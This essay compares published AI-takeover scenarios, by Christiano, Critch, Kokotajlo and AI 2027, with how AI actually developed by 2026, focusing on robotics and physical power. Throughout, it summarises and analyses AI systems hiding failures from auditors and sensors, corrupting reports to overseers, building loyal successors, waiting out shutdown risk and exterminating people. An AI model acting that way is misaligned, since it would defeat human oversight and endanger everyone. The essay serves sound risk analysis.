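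Nearly all of the collaboration's work was theoretical. Its only experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months trying to work with diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. The team then moved to silicon, had more success, and made a tiny mechanical switch. titotal found little sign that the diamond research continued after about 2013.

Moriarty's difficulties were practical. Diamond surfaces were hard to prepare, and the tip of the team's instrument was hard to repair when it lost its shape. titotal points out that theorists can easily miss problems like these. An AI that designed a nanofactory entirely by calculation might miss them too, and would then need laboratories, people to work in them, and time for failed experiments.

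*Grey goo is unlikely* raises a chemical objection. Its title refers to an old fear that tiny self-copying machines would consume everything around them. The paper argues that a machine could make atoms react in exactly the right way only with something very much like an enzyme, one of the large molecules that control reactions in living cells. This suggests that molecular machines might have to resemble living things much more than factories. It doesn't rule out self-copying machines, since bacteria already copy themselves.

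Defenders of the shortcut can fairly reply that one failed approach by a small, poorly funded group of humans is weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one critic called the evidence broadly irrelevant to the disagreement. titotal answered that the article examined one method Yudkowsky had proposed and never claimed to refute AI risk as a whole.

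Much of the dispute is about how far thinking can replace experiments. In Nautilus, Prometheus has already worked out the next steps, so the scientists skip most of the usual trial and error, and progress depends on how fast they can learn. That may be realistic where existing theory is accurate and the calculations are manageable, but it is much less plausible where nobody has yet made the measurements a good calculation would need. A very capable AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but it would still have to wait for some of the results.

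The shortcut can also put people off the wider argument. A participant in the online discussion *For FAI* (short for "friendly AI") wrote that a leap from smart computers to nanobots would once have made them dismiss the whole subject as soft science fiction. That would have been a mistake, because in Karnofsky's argument the AIs could use rented servers, ordinary factories and human allies instead of nanobots. Building an army this way would take longer, however, and until they had one the AIs would depend on people who could betray them and on servers that someone could switch off.

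## The view that people will hand over the factories and drones

The AIs in Bostrom's and Karnofsky's stories have to acquire their physical means, mostly in secret. In another group of stories, companies and armed forces have already put AI in charge of factories, warehouses and weapons by the time anything goes wrong, because it was cheaper or faster than people and because competitors were doing the same.

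A well-known early version of this view is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Christiano thought the usual picture, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong, and he described two other ways AI could go wrong.

In one account, machine learning is best at goals that people can easily measure, because it works by trial and error. A police force can count complaints more easily than it can tell whether it has prevented crime, so an AI that has to improve the figures may end up suppressing complaints. People notice and patch such problems for a while, but eventually the whole system becomes too complicated to patch. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

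Christiano's other scenario begins with AI systems that seek influence. Such a system would do well in training because behaving well would get it deployed, so its developers would struggle to remove it. It would stay helpful for as long as that served its aims. Then, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems might fail or turn on people at once that nobody could recover. Christiano also imagined a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. The leaders panic and respond, but their response may run into the same problem.

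### A boom that nobody can follow

Christiano's longer story from 2021 shows more clearly how the machines come to control so much. It starts with an investment boom. Machine-learning systems begin to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and help to design new factories and the robots inside them. Defence contractors use them to design drones, and the US Department of Defense uses them to decide what to buy and how to deploy it. Everyone expects automated systems to manage the drones in battle, because people couldn't keep up with fighting between machines. The defence establishment is scared, but its top priority is to keep the boom going at least as fast in America as in China.

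Soon people can't tell whether a factory design is any good by looking at it, so they judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders and that American cities survive in elaborate war games. Embarrassing failures along the way include an AI adviser that puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme and a factory that colludes with its auditors to report nonexistent revenue. In one war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt its outgoing communications so that all seems well.

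People easily fix these problems by penalising the AI systems when a fraud later comes to light, adding cameras and satellites, and auditing the auditors. But all these fixes train the systems to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. That is nearly the same as having no problem while people understand and control the cameras.

Drones then become so widespread that one could do serious harm without anyone being able to trace it to its owner. Every city needs automated defences, since drones would otherwise come to steal, kidnap and extort. The threat never gets that bad, because governments bring in surveillance and rules that make attacks traceable. Nobody is dying, so the rules and the treaties between states appear to work. By now, though, AI systems maintain the rules, and an inspector who wants to know whether a factory makes widgets or weapons has to ask another AI. People could still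 shut the new factories down, but they are healthier and happier in every way they can measure, and a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant.

In the final stage, after machines have been running the factories and the army for years, the systems for detecting problems break down, and no report shows the failure. The machines sabotage or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres, and replace the training data with data that always shows good news. People had relied on these sensors and records to keep the machines in check. The machines stop or kill those who try to intervene.

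Christiano thought things would probably turn out less extreme than in this story, where making AI trustworthy is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expected. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He guessed that the world would take between 3 and 30 years to go from slightly strange to unrecognisable. The story assumes about three, which he found a bit fast, and he thought it would be much less frightening if progress were much slower.

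### Critch's production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a similar story but puts more of the blame on competition. Technology companies sell an assistant that studies a firm's cash flows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind, so the software spreads through almost every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.

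The most automated firms, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, start to trade mainly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Critch calls this network the "production web", and it eventually needs nothing from outside companies. Most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages. Its goods are so cheap that legal cases against it are hard to bring, because competition law is based on harm to consumers. It also stops using banks because they are too slow, which leaves regulators without a record of its transactions.

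People eventually agree that the companies are endangering them. By then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The web then uses up or destroys things people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules attract the business and boom, and the strict ones either relax their rules or lose importance. The ending stays the same, which Critch compares to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI might have just as little effect on where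 an economy is heading.

In a much faster version, automated trading organisations commission their own mines and fortified plants within six months. Early in the second year, they build factories that build factories. Each takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so one could become roughly 280,000 in a week (6⁷) if none ran short of materials. The organisations also send armed drones to press some heads of state to give up their nuclear weapons. This version would require very advanced robotics, and Critch's argument about competition doesn't depend on it.

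Christiano was not convinced that competition alone could produce such an ending. He asked why an AI that really pursued what its company's shareholders wanted wouldn't explain the danger to the board and put some effort into securing food and oxygen. Critch replied that boards would give up their own oversight because regular meetings to check the AI's decisions would slow their companies down. Each board would cancel its meetings while wishing that other boards would stop cancelling theirs.

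More trustworthy AI would help a lot in Christiano's story, but in Critch's, companies or governments would also have to agree to slow down together. Critch's answer explains well how boards lose track of their companies, though it doesn't explain as well why an AI loyal to its owners would let those owners run out of air.

### The armies that readers missed

Carl Shulman, whose phrase about dry tinder Karnofsky borrowed, wrote in a comment on the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that its phrasing had misled readers into thinking its scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control of the world. He argued that every army worth anything would be robotic by that stage, so AI systems in conflict with people would have military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. He pointed to a Vox article that had described one scenario as mere human irrelevance and had taken "influence"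 to mean skill at persuading people.

Christiano agreed that Vox had got this wrong, and said that controlling the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. But he didn't want to emphasise the military. He thought that because humanity isn't united and AI systems would have easier ways to succeed, they would probably do so before they were strong enough to win a clean war. Emphasising the military might also make people think that unity would solve the problem. Shulman answered that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion either way, and that readers should understand this. Christiano conceded that he had failed to convey the end state. In the failure that begins with measurement, he expected a robot takeover perhaps a year or so after people had lost control.

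Shulman was right about what the stories imply, and his point makes them more like the films than they first appear. They still differ from a robot uprising in an important way, because the physical power is in place before any conflict, with drones already guarding the cities for the people who bought them. *R.U.R.* is the closest of the older stories, but its robots rebel openly.

In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Christiano said that unless people were really careful, AI would be running "most militaries that mattered". Yet by default he expected something much less visible than a great battle. He compared humanity to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

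This kind of takeover can happen only after the handover has gone a long way. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), Christiano described the catastrophe he considered most likely, in which AI systems are running factories and data centres, designing and operating robots, and ready to fight a war before anything bad happens. He thought that if every system trained with deep learning had turned against people at the time of the talk, people would probably have been OK. So far, events have happened in a different order than in his 2021 story, since AI became very good at writing code before it ran many factories.

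### Whether people would really let go

The argument behind these stories is that competition rewards whoever delegates more to AI, that people delegate faster than they come to understand the systems, and that machines then control the use of force.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues in detail that competition has this effect. A company can copy a trained AI for the cost of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay minimum wages and social security and meet safety standards for people, but not for software. States face similar pressure from other states, especially in defence.

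An obvious objection is that the handover would be slow. In the debate with Cotra, Lee drew on years of writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots to argue that anything physical takes far longer than software. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* suggests that AI's harms, such as inequality, may mirror those of earlier technologies, and recommends making society more resilient. A slow handover would give engineers time to learn what the machines were doing and lawmakers time to respond.

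Christiano told Filan that he expected only one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete, partly because the cost of getting the same work out of an AI system halves in roughly a year. That rate is a better guide to progress in software than to the pace of physical construction. But if competition keeps pushing people to hand over factories and drones, slow adoption only delays the handover.

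Another objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for having society slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Both include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke political movements and serious conflict well before the technology arrives, which could slow, reverse or redirect its spread.

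The stories do contain some resistance. In Christiano's 2019 essay, states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily, and the 2021 story has regulations and treaties that work for a long time. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), which concerns a world where AI is generally as capable as people, adds that institutions lose the ability to judge for themselves once they treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. But these replies mostly assume that governments fail to act together. If the main powers agreed to limit automation and could check on one another, each would lose much less by slowing down. Jedlička is right that there is too little in the stories about how hard people might push for such an agreement.

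Christiano noted in the 2023 talk that most people already depend on things they can't explain, such as an Amazon warehouse, but somebody at Amazon does know how the warehouse works. In his scenario nobody has that kind of knowledge, and AI systems do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. He expects this in good futures as well, so the risk depends heavily on whether the monitors would fail at the same time as the systems they watch. Shulman doubted that people would remain only partly in control for long. He thought that if AI systems were fairly trustworthy, people would quickly use them to build better ones and undo the damage, and that if people had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything.

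Armed forces could require a person to approve every use of force. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that an arms race will weaken this rule, because commanders will conclude that faster and cheaper systems should replace human operators. Even where the rule survives, it may fail, because officers who see only what a machine reports can't do much to check it. In Critch's story about two countries with automated systems for detecting attacks, officers decide whether to retaliate, but a malfunction gives them false information and they start a war that kills everyone.

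Soldiers can also refuse orders, which limits what any government can do with its army. Kulveit and colleagues warn that automated forces would weaken this limit. The danger is serious, but at first it would mainly help human dictators, since the machines would still obey their commander. The paper on arms control suggests that each country could insist that its adversaries keep people in charge of their weapons. A government might distrust its rival's soldiers and still prefer them to a fully autonomous force with no compassion.

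Even a very large handover need not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the rules. Christiano gave Filan two reasons why this handover might be harder to reverse. First, the AI systems could stop people from taking the work back, in a world that might have 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems. This assumes, as Karnofsky does, that most of the AI systems would side against people. Second, people might have nothing else to delegate to that worked nearly as well. That could prevent a reversal even if the machines were perfectly obedient, because a country that switched off its automated army would have to trust its neighbours to do the same.

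## How capable AI arrived, scored against the earlier stories

In Christiano's 2021 story, AI runs factories and building sites before it does anything alarming. In reality, the public first got a chatbot, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 as a web page with a text box. It could hold a conversation, write a passable essay and produce short programs, but it often made things up. By the end of 2023, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, as Collier noted in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

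Coding agents followed. They edit and test the files of a software project, and in 2025 they became everyday tools for programmers. By late 2026 they could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Physical work changed much less. Amazon has used warehouse robots for over a decade, yet it employs about 1.2 million people in the United States, three times as many as in 2018, according to Exame's *Menos motoristas, mais drones* (2026). Internal documents that The New York Times revealed in October 2025 describe a plan to automate 75% of Amazon's operations, but even that would only keep the American workforce level while sales doubled. Amazon called the documents genuine but incomplete.

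### Why proofs came before housework

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that animals have been seeing, walking and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and evolution has made these skills so efficient that we hardly notice using them. Abstract reasoning is much newer and we aren't very good at it, so it feels difficult to us but is easier for a machine to match.

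Moravec's paradox suggests that computers would prove theorems before they could do laundry, but it explains little about when. Draughts and language are both recent skills in evolutionary terms, yet computers played decent draughts decades before they could hold a decent conversation. Much of what had to change first was the supply of data.

A language model trains by predicting what comes next in a text, so the text itself supplies the correct answers. People had been putting text online for years, but hardly anyone had been recording physical details such as how hard they squeeze a tomato. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes how companies have tried to make up for this lack of data. Google set up an "arm farm", where robot arms attempted tasks around the clock, and later closed it. Others have paid people to do chores with robot grippers or to steer robots remotely.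 Simulations could provide more practice, but they are hard to make realistic enough for complicated tasks.

Trial and error is also much faster and safer in software than in the physical world. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the attempts that score well more likely in future. If the problem is a piece of code, each attempt uses a little computing, and thousands can run at once. A single robot that needs one minute to try to load a dishwasher would take about a week to make 10,000 attempts, not counting the time needed to put the plates back and clear up broken ones. Physical failures can also kill people, for example when a self-driving car makes a mistake.

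Robots have worse hands than humans. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands mentioned in Inference Magazine have 17 and 94 sensors. Better software can't add touch sensors to a hand, and new materials need real-world tests, such as a month of hard use.

A commenter on the article doubted that hands were the main problem. The commenter argued that people can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in a few hours and then do useful housework with it, so a sufficiently capable AI ought to manage the same. This is a good reason to think existing robots could do more than they do. But a human operator has a lifetime of practice at seeing and grasping, which the AI lacks.

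### Ten stories compared with the record

The older stories differ in the medium in which AI first became capable, the order in which its abilities arrived, the source of its physical power, and who held that power.

By December 2026, it is fairly clear that AI became capable in text and code first, starting with conversation, then programming, then long software tasks and major proofs. Manual skill lagged behind. AI systems that control machines mostly do so because a company or a government bought the machines and installed the software. Those owners, and the governments above them, still make the final decisions about how the machines are used. In November 2026, for example, California banned the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every other state, as ABC News reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi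 rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

In the table, "matched" means that the part of a story where AI is about as capable as today's agrees with these answers, and "missed" means that it conflicts with them. "Not yet testable" means that the answer depends on a stage the world hasn't reached. The dates in the fiction don't affect the marks.

| Story | Medium | Order of abilities | Source of physical power | Who held it |
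|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | Missed: workers with bodies | Missed: manual labour comes first | Matched: people buy the robots and arm them | Matched: owners and governments, until the revolt |
| *Colossus* (1966, film 1970) | Matched: a computer with no robots | Missed: it gets missiles before anyone knows what it can do | Not yet testable: a government hands over its nuclear weapons | Not yet testable: the computer |
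| *The Terminator* and its sequels (1984 onwards) | Missed: the computers prove themselves by flying bombers | Missed: flying and fighting come first | Not yet testable: a military handover, then automated factories | Not yet testable: Skynet |
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Matched: software with an internet connection | Not yet testable: the AI is beyond today's from the start | Not yet testable: molecular machines | Not yet testable: the AI |
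| Bostrom (2014) | Matched: a program | Missed: it redesigns itself before it does much else | Not yet testable: hired or deceived helpers, then its own inventions | Not yet testable: the AI |
| Tegmark (2017) | Matched: messages, documents and programs | Matched: online work, then films, then robots | Matched: paid engineers build its data centres | Missed: one secret team |
| Christiano (2021) | Missed: factories and construction | Missed: physical industry advances alongside software | Matched: companies and armed forces buy it | Matched: people, who can still shut it down |
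| Critch (2021) | Matched: office software | Matched: office work before self-sufficient industry | Not yet testable: robots that can build almost anything | Not yet testable: companies with no people in charge |
| *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | Matched: chatbots | Matched: chatbots, then assistants | Not yet testable: the story stops before a takeover | Not yet testable, for the same reason |
| Karnofsky (2022) | Matched: remote work at a computer | Matched: computer work before robots | Not yet testable: a headquarters that human allies help to obtain | Not yet testable: the AIs |

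Some of these marks are debatable. Skynet is a computer system, so *The Terminator* arguably was right that AI would arrive as software. But in the second film the government trusts Skynet because Cyberdyne's computers have flown stealth bombers so well, which makes skill at operating a machine the first sign of capable AI. Critch tells the production-web story in several versions. In one, managers lose their work before engineers do. In another, engineers lose theirs first, which is closer to what happened. In both, office work is automated before industry becomes self-sufficient, so the mark stays the same.

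Tegmark is the only author in the table who was wrong about who would hold the power. In his story, the Omegas keep a single AI secret and have no serious rival, whereas in reality several companies sell competing models to the public. A secret project could still overtake these companies, but it would follow a long public race that the story doesn't have.

The matches on physical power were also easy to get right. Nearly every new machine starts out as something people buy and own, so Čapek and Christiano needed no special insight into AI to predict this. Seven of the ten stories can't yet be tested on physical power, because they place it at a stage when AI is more capable than it is now.

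### Christiano's factories, mark by mark

Christiano's 2021 story opens with machine learning starting to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and only then mentions assistants that help people write code. In December 2026, AI agents can complete long programming jobs on their own, while people still run most factories. So the story was wrong about where capable AI would arrive first, though less wrong than a story with no software in it. This holds even if the story begins in the middle of a boom, after years of chatbots that Christiano had no reason to describe, because its AI is still only helping programmers when it starts to run factories.

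Christiano's story is further off on the order of events. AI moves into building, finance, weapons design and software at roughly the same time, and its early frauds already involve factories and drones. When software comes first, people meet their first dishonest AI agents in code and documents, where they can record every step and rerun the test. They may get several years of practice before such systems control much machinery. But the AI that eventually controls factories may be far more capable than the one Christiano imagined there at the start.

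Money explains why the story matches events on the source of physical power, and something like its investment boom has come. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $24 billion a year earlier, mostly on servers, networks and data centres for AI (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has its agreement with OpenAI. But the real boom has mostly bought places to run software, built by people, while in the story robots build the computing clusters and the boom also pays for automated factories.

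The story's account of who held power matches events only in its early part, when people could still scrap the new factories if they accepted the military disadvantage. The ending, in which machines seize the data centres and feed themselves good news, remains untested, and a late start in the factories does not rule it out.

### A forecast with chatbots and no robots

*What 2026 looks like*, another story from 2021, did much better on the opening. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT was released. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 he could, then assumed it had come true and wrote 2023 from there, continuing year by year. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly.

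In Kokotajlo's story, the chatbots of 2022 are fun to talk to but erratic and not much use for anything important. Excitement peaks in 2023. By 2025, developers focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, in arrangements of several models that he called bureaucracies. In 2026, AI assistants start doing serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people regularly talk to chatbots.

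He made his predictions by asking what people would obviously try next. If a model predicts text well, someone will train it to answer questions, then let it write notes to itself while it works, and then have several copies check one another. All these steps take place inside a computer, which may be why he could predict so far ahead.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) split the story's entries for 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and graded 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. (The post's own totals undercount the last two groups by one each.) The share graded completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so the exact figures don't mean much. Still, getting over half right is impressive for a story, since every added detail is another chance to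 be wrong. The grader thought the technical predictions had done better than the social ones, and that Kokotajlo had, if anything, underestimated AI. In a 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably been wrong about one social prediction, that AI propaganda would split the internet into separate political territories.

One of the worst misses was about physical infrastructure. In Kokotajlo's story, the chip shortage eases in 2024 because the industry has had time to build "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). The grader found seven that had opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced ones.

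When Collier brought up the factories, Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast they would be built. Collier then raised the broader suspicion that people who expect rapid AI progress may be right about software but underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo said he used to believe this but now thought it was a myth.

Kokotajlo's first piece of evidence was that he had underestimated how widely people would use AI. He had forecast hundreds of millions of chatbot users, and he reckoned there were already billions. Collier pointed out that this wasn't the question. A chatbot can gain a million users without any new construction. Kokotajlo then gave the better answer that chip factories are only one physical thing among many. He had never forecast humanoid robots everywhere, and he had said there would be no self-driving cars.

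### Half a million driverless rides a week

In Kokotajlo's entry for 2023, self-driving cars and drone delivery "don't seem to be happening anytime soon". Most people in the story think current AI can't handle the complexity of the real world. A few think it could if the models were a hundred times bigger, or if the cars could crash a hundred thousand times while they learned. Nobody can afford to try either.

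This was a fair description in 2023, though a few small driverless services already existed. It has become less accurate since. By November 2026 Waymo had several thousand cars and was selling more than 500,000 rides a week, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo stoppt autonome Fahrten auf US-Autobahnen* (2026). The company gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and Hong counted 15 American cities where it operates. Baidu runs fully driverless taxis in Chinese and Gulf cities including Shenzhen and Dubai (Baidu, 2026). It puts its robotaxi service's footprint at 30 cities, though it is still testing in London and Hong Kong.

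The cars also seem to drive well. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 3.77, as El Español reported in *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo's rate was 82% lower. The figures come from Waymo, which has an interest in looking safe, but the gap is wide enough that its cars would still come out ahead even if the calculations favored them considerably.

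Waymo's service still has clear limits. California banned it from freeways after three of its cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November and, the next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. It was the second freeway stoppage of the year. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the first lasted more than two months. Hubbard also found that Waymo's staff had to help stopped cars remotely about four times per hundred rides in California, and that the cars drove nearly half of their miles there without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

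Waymo's cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for less than one mile in 10,000. But Kokotajlo's forecast was about whether this would happen soon, and it has.

Drone delivery is further behind. Amazon says it has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages by drone in 2026, but in September the service had only 11 bases, and its drones carry at most 2.3 kilograms, according to Exame. According to Greenawalt's *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities* (2026), the company plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as in August. One base can serve several neighbouring towns, so the number of towns overstates the size of the expansion.

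Kokotajlo expected chip factories too soon and driverless cars too late. He can't really count the car forecast as a success, but it helps his case against Collier, because two errors in opposite directions don't show that forecasters generally underrate physical delays. Two errors are also far too few to show that this tendency is a myth.

Waymo could put its software into cars that existing factories already made. Driving also requires unusually little dexterity, since a car has few controls and mainly has to avoid touching anything. A chip factory, by contrast, needs years of construction and specialised equipment before it can make a single chip. If this difference generalises, AI could spread quickly through machines that people already produce in large numbers, and much more slowly wherever it first needs new factories or better robotic hands.

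### How much a good or bad score proves

The second *Terminator* film dates its nuclear war to 29 August 1997. The date passed without a war, but this didn't hurt the film's reputation. Its makers wanted a frightening story and could choose any opening that led to the ending they had in mind. Kokotajlo says that most authors write this way, backwards from the ending. A wrong opening in a film is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it may reveal something about what audiences learned to expect.

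Christiano wanted to show how people could lose control without noticing, and Karnofsky wanted to show that AIs without bodies could win. Neither was writing entertainment or predicting what would happen by a given date, so a wrong detail weakens their arguments only if the arguments depend on it. Christiano's argument depends on people coming to rely on machines they can't check, which could happen even if programming were automated ten years before factories.

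Success is also hard to interpret. A story without robots will look accurate for as long as robots are slow to arrive. People had reasons to remember the ten well-known stories in the table, so the share of matches can't show how well writers before ChatGPT did in general. Kokotajlo made a fair request of critics who find mistakes with hindsight, asking them to produce a story of their own from 2021 that was just as detailed and more accurate.

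It is harder to say whether Kokotajlo's record should make people trust his later and more extreme forecasts. Collier, who found parts of *AI 2027* implausible, asked how much the earlier story's success should change her mind. Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He pointed out that the later scenario covers fewer years but many more changes in technology, which probably makes it harder to get right.

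The 2021 story stops at 2026 because Kokotajlo found the next part difficult to write, as he explained in a note added after ChatGPT came out. In his unfinished draft, an AI takeover happens in 2027. He suspected that many readers who expected such events to be decades away had found the story about right without noticing where it was going. He challenged them to name an ability that a takeover would need and that AI didn't already have, at least in a weak form, in his version of 2026. One obvious candidate is physical work, since by his own account he had not forecast any robots.

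## The view that robots are needed to finish a takeover

Many people who are very worried about AI would accept physical work as an answer to Kokotajlo's challenge. An AI that killed everyone would soon have to repair its own power supply, and today's AI has almost no means of doing so. These people disagree about how reassuring this is.

### Why a disembodied AI could not outlive people

An AI runs on chips, which need electricity. Power stations need fuel and maintenance, cooling pumps fail, storms bring down cables, and replacements for burnt-out chips have to come from a factory. At present people do this work or look after the machines that do it. If everyone died, the servers would stop once the fuel or some vital spare part ran out. So an AI that had to keep running to achieve its aims would need machines that could take over this work before it got rid of people.

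Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, turned this requirement into a milestone that people could try to forecast. She calls AIs self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely without people.

Making new hardware is much harder than keeping existing servers running. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that the AIs might at first multiply without new hardware, by making themselves smaller so that more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they could shrink no further, and might then need robots to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Later, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat and pollution from their own industry.

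Whether AI reaches Cotra's milestone depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be able to maintain a power station with robots, but if the owners still employed human engineers, no robots would be there when the engineers died. The AI might then struggle to build robots before the grid failed, though Cotra says it might find a creative solution.

Because of that possibility, the argument needs a small correction. On the day it attacks, an AI needs only enough robots, stored parts and working power stations to become self-sufficient before something essential breaks.

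The argument also depends on the AI wanting to keep running and judging its own position correctly. It gives no reason to feel safe from an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed or wrongly thinks it can manage alone.

### Ruling people, or ruling without them

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, sorts outcomes by whether they require robots. An AI could kill everyone without robots, but it would not survive either. It could also become the world's dominant power without robots by enslaving people. Only an AI that wanted to rule a world without people would need robots that could run everything.

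An AI that ruled while it still needed human workers would already have taken over, a possibility Cotra also allows for. In their debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, discussed a society in which people would wear cameras and earpieces and an AI would tell them exactly what to do. Lee thought this would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

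An AI that relied on people to repair its servers would have the same problem as Colossus, because those people could sabotage the servers. They could also refuse to work, and the AI couldn't kill them all in response because it would still need them. But they would have to know what they were working for and be able to organise. An AI that kept its workers comfortable, or hid behind human managers, might never face a strike.

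The LessWrong post also describes how an AI could get rid of its human workers even if nanotechnology and vast superhuman intelligence were impossible. The AI first takes power in one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to an elected politician. It then spends about a year building robots that build more robots. Some are humanoids, which it uses to operate machinery designed for people, not to fight. Chip factories are the hardest part. The AI attacks the rest of the world only when all this is ready.

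The middle stage is dangerous for the AI because other countries might see the factories and bomb them. The post presents nanotechnology as the best candidate partly because an AI could build it quickly and out of sight. With ordinary robots, the AI would have to build an industry comparable in size to the whole world economy and keep it hidden. That seems hard, because foreign governments would presumably notice the enormous amounts of ore and electricity it used.

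### The robot build-up in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025), the AI does not need to hide its factories, because governments ask for them. The scenario has two endings, and in the "race" ending, AI takes over and kills almost everyone.

The story begins with software, at a fictional American company called OpenBrain that concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has an AI that can do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply. By September it is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using the model.

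Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By December 2027 Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. In the story, this is probably the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

Yet Agent-5 doesn't attack. People could probably still switch it off. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that people still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and might stop the AI permanently or delay it for a long time. Agent-5 hopes to spread through space eventually, so it loses very little by waiting a few years. Meanwhile, it persuades people to supply the machines it lacks.

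In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons. China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both governments create special economic zones, where they waive most regulations and let AI plan the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs move to the zones for very high pay, and Agent-5 guides their building work through phones and augmented-reality glasses. The zones make some weapons and consumer goods but use most of their capacity to expand. By the end of the year they are producing a million robots a month.

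In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop the arms race and replace their AIs with a single system, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The old AIs help design it and make sure it serves them instead. By the end of the year the zones are overcrowded with robots, and new ones have opened around the world. Hardly anyone does work the robots still need. One remaining job is finding unused equipment and selling it for scrap.

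The robots and their factories have filled the zones and much of the ocean by early 2030. Consensus-1 builds around human settlements for about three months, then decides the people are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

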